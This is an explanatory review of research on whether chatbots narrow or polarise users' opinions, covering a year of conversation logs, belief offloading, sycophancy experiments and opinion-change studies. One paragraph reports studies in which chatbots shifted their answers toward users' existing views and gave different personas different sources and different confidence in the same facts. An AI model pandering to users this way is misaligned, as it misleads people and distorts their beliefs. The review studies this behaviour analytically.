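Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 real-world conversations from a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models for a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages by how closely related the concepts were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend in variety turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, six analyses all suggested that variety fell after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

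Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not sure why the drops happened. A larger problem is that the measure captures what people write about, not what they believe. Two users who argue about abortion from opposite sides would probably count as similar, so variety could fall while disagreement stayed the same. The data also can't show that a newer version absorbed views that an older version had spread, which would have to happen for there to be a loop.

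### Confirmed in different views or moved to the same view

Lock-in would leave everyone with the same view, while mirroring would make people more certain of the different views they already hold. People call both outcomes echo chambers, and Qiu and colleagues point out that personalising a model would replace one large chamber with many small ones. But the two need different remedies, because a model that gave everyone the same answer would end mirroring but could speed up convergence on a single view.

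Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe how people's beliefs could converge even if chatbots don't flatter them. They use "belief offloading" for cases where a person's belief depends on what a chatbot told them, the person acts on it, and it keeps guiding them. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. The newcomer becomes a regular customer and starts to identify with a "posh" crowd, though a cheaper shop would have suited their values better. If many newcomers ask the same model, they may all end up shopping at the same place.

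The paper is conceptual and has no new data, and the example is arguably closer to a habit than a belief. Whether offloading produces convergence also depends on whether the model gives different people the same answer. Guingrich and colleagues count it as offloading when someone keeps a belief because a chatbot continues to affirm it, and they expect a chatbot with memory to entrench what each user already thinks.

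| What to measure | Everyone confirmed in a different view | Everyone moved to the same view |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to users with opposing views | Different | Much the same |
| Average opinion | About the same | Closer to the model's answer |
| Spread of opinions | As wide or wider | Narrower |
| Confidence | Higher | Higher |

Many of the experiments on sycophancy measure rising confidence, but that can't distinguish the two. Studies of chatbots' answers help only a little more. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok in conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, using simulated users who had different political personas but never stated their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, recommended different news sources to different personas and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.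 But the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch found that all the main chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions and towards moderate ones that experts share. UnHerd published a critique calling his analysis questionable.

Both findings could be right. Suppose two users are at 10 and 90 on a political scale, and a chatbot that would otherwise say 50 tells the first user 30 and the second 70. Each answer is shifted towards the user's view but is still more moderate than that view. If each user moves halfway to the answer they heard, they end up at 20 and 80, closer together than before. The answers alone therefore can't show whether users will move apart.

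*DeliberationBench* measured the opinions of 4,088 people before and after they talked to a chatbot. Six models from different companies changed opinions in similar ways, which suggests that chatbots may push people in a common direction. The spread of opinions grew by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but this increase was not clearly larger than the change among people who had talked to a chatbot about travel (p = .07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed. In the deliberative polls used for comparison, both the spread and the partisan gap had shrunk. A single conversation therefore did not clearly bring opinions closer together or move them further apart.

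People's opinions could also move closer to those of others who use the same product and further from everyone else's. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared five search systems on 11,000 real queries and found that different systems could return different sources and framings for the same query. To detect such a split in opinion, researchers would have to compare users of different chatbots, since an average over all users would hide it.
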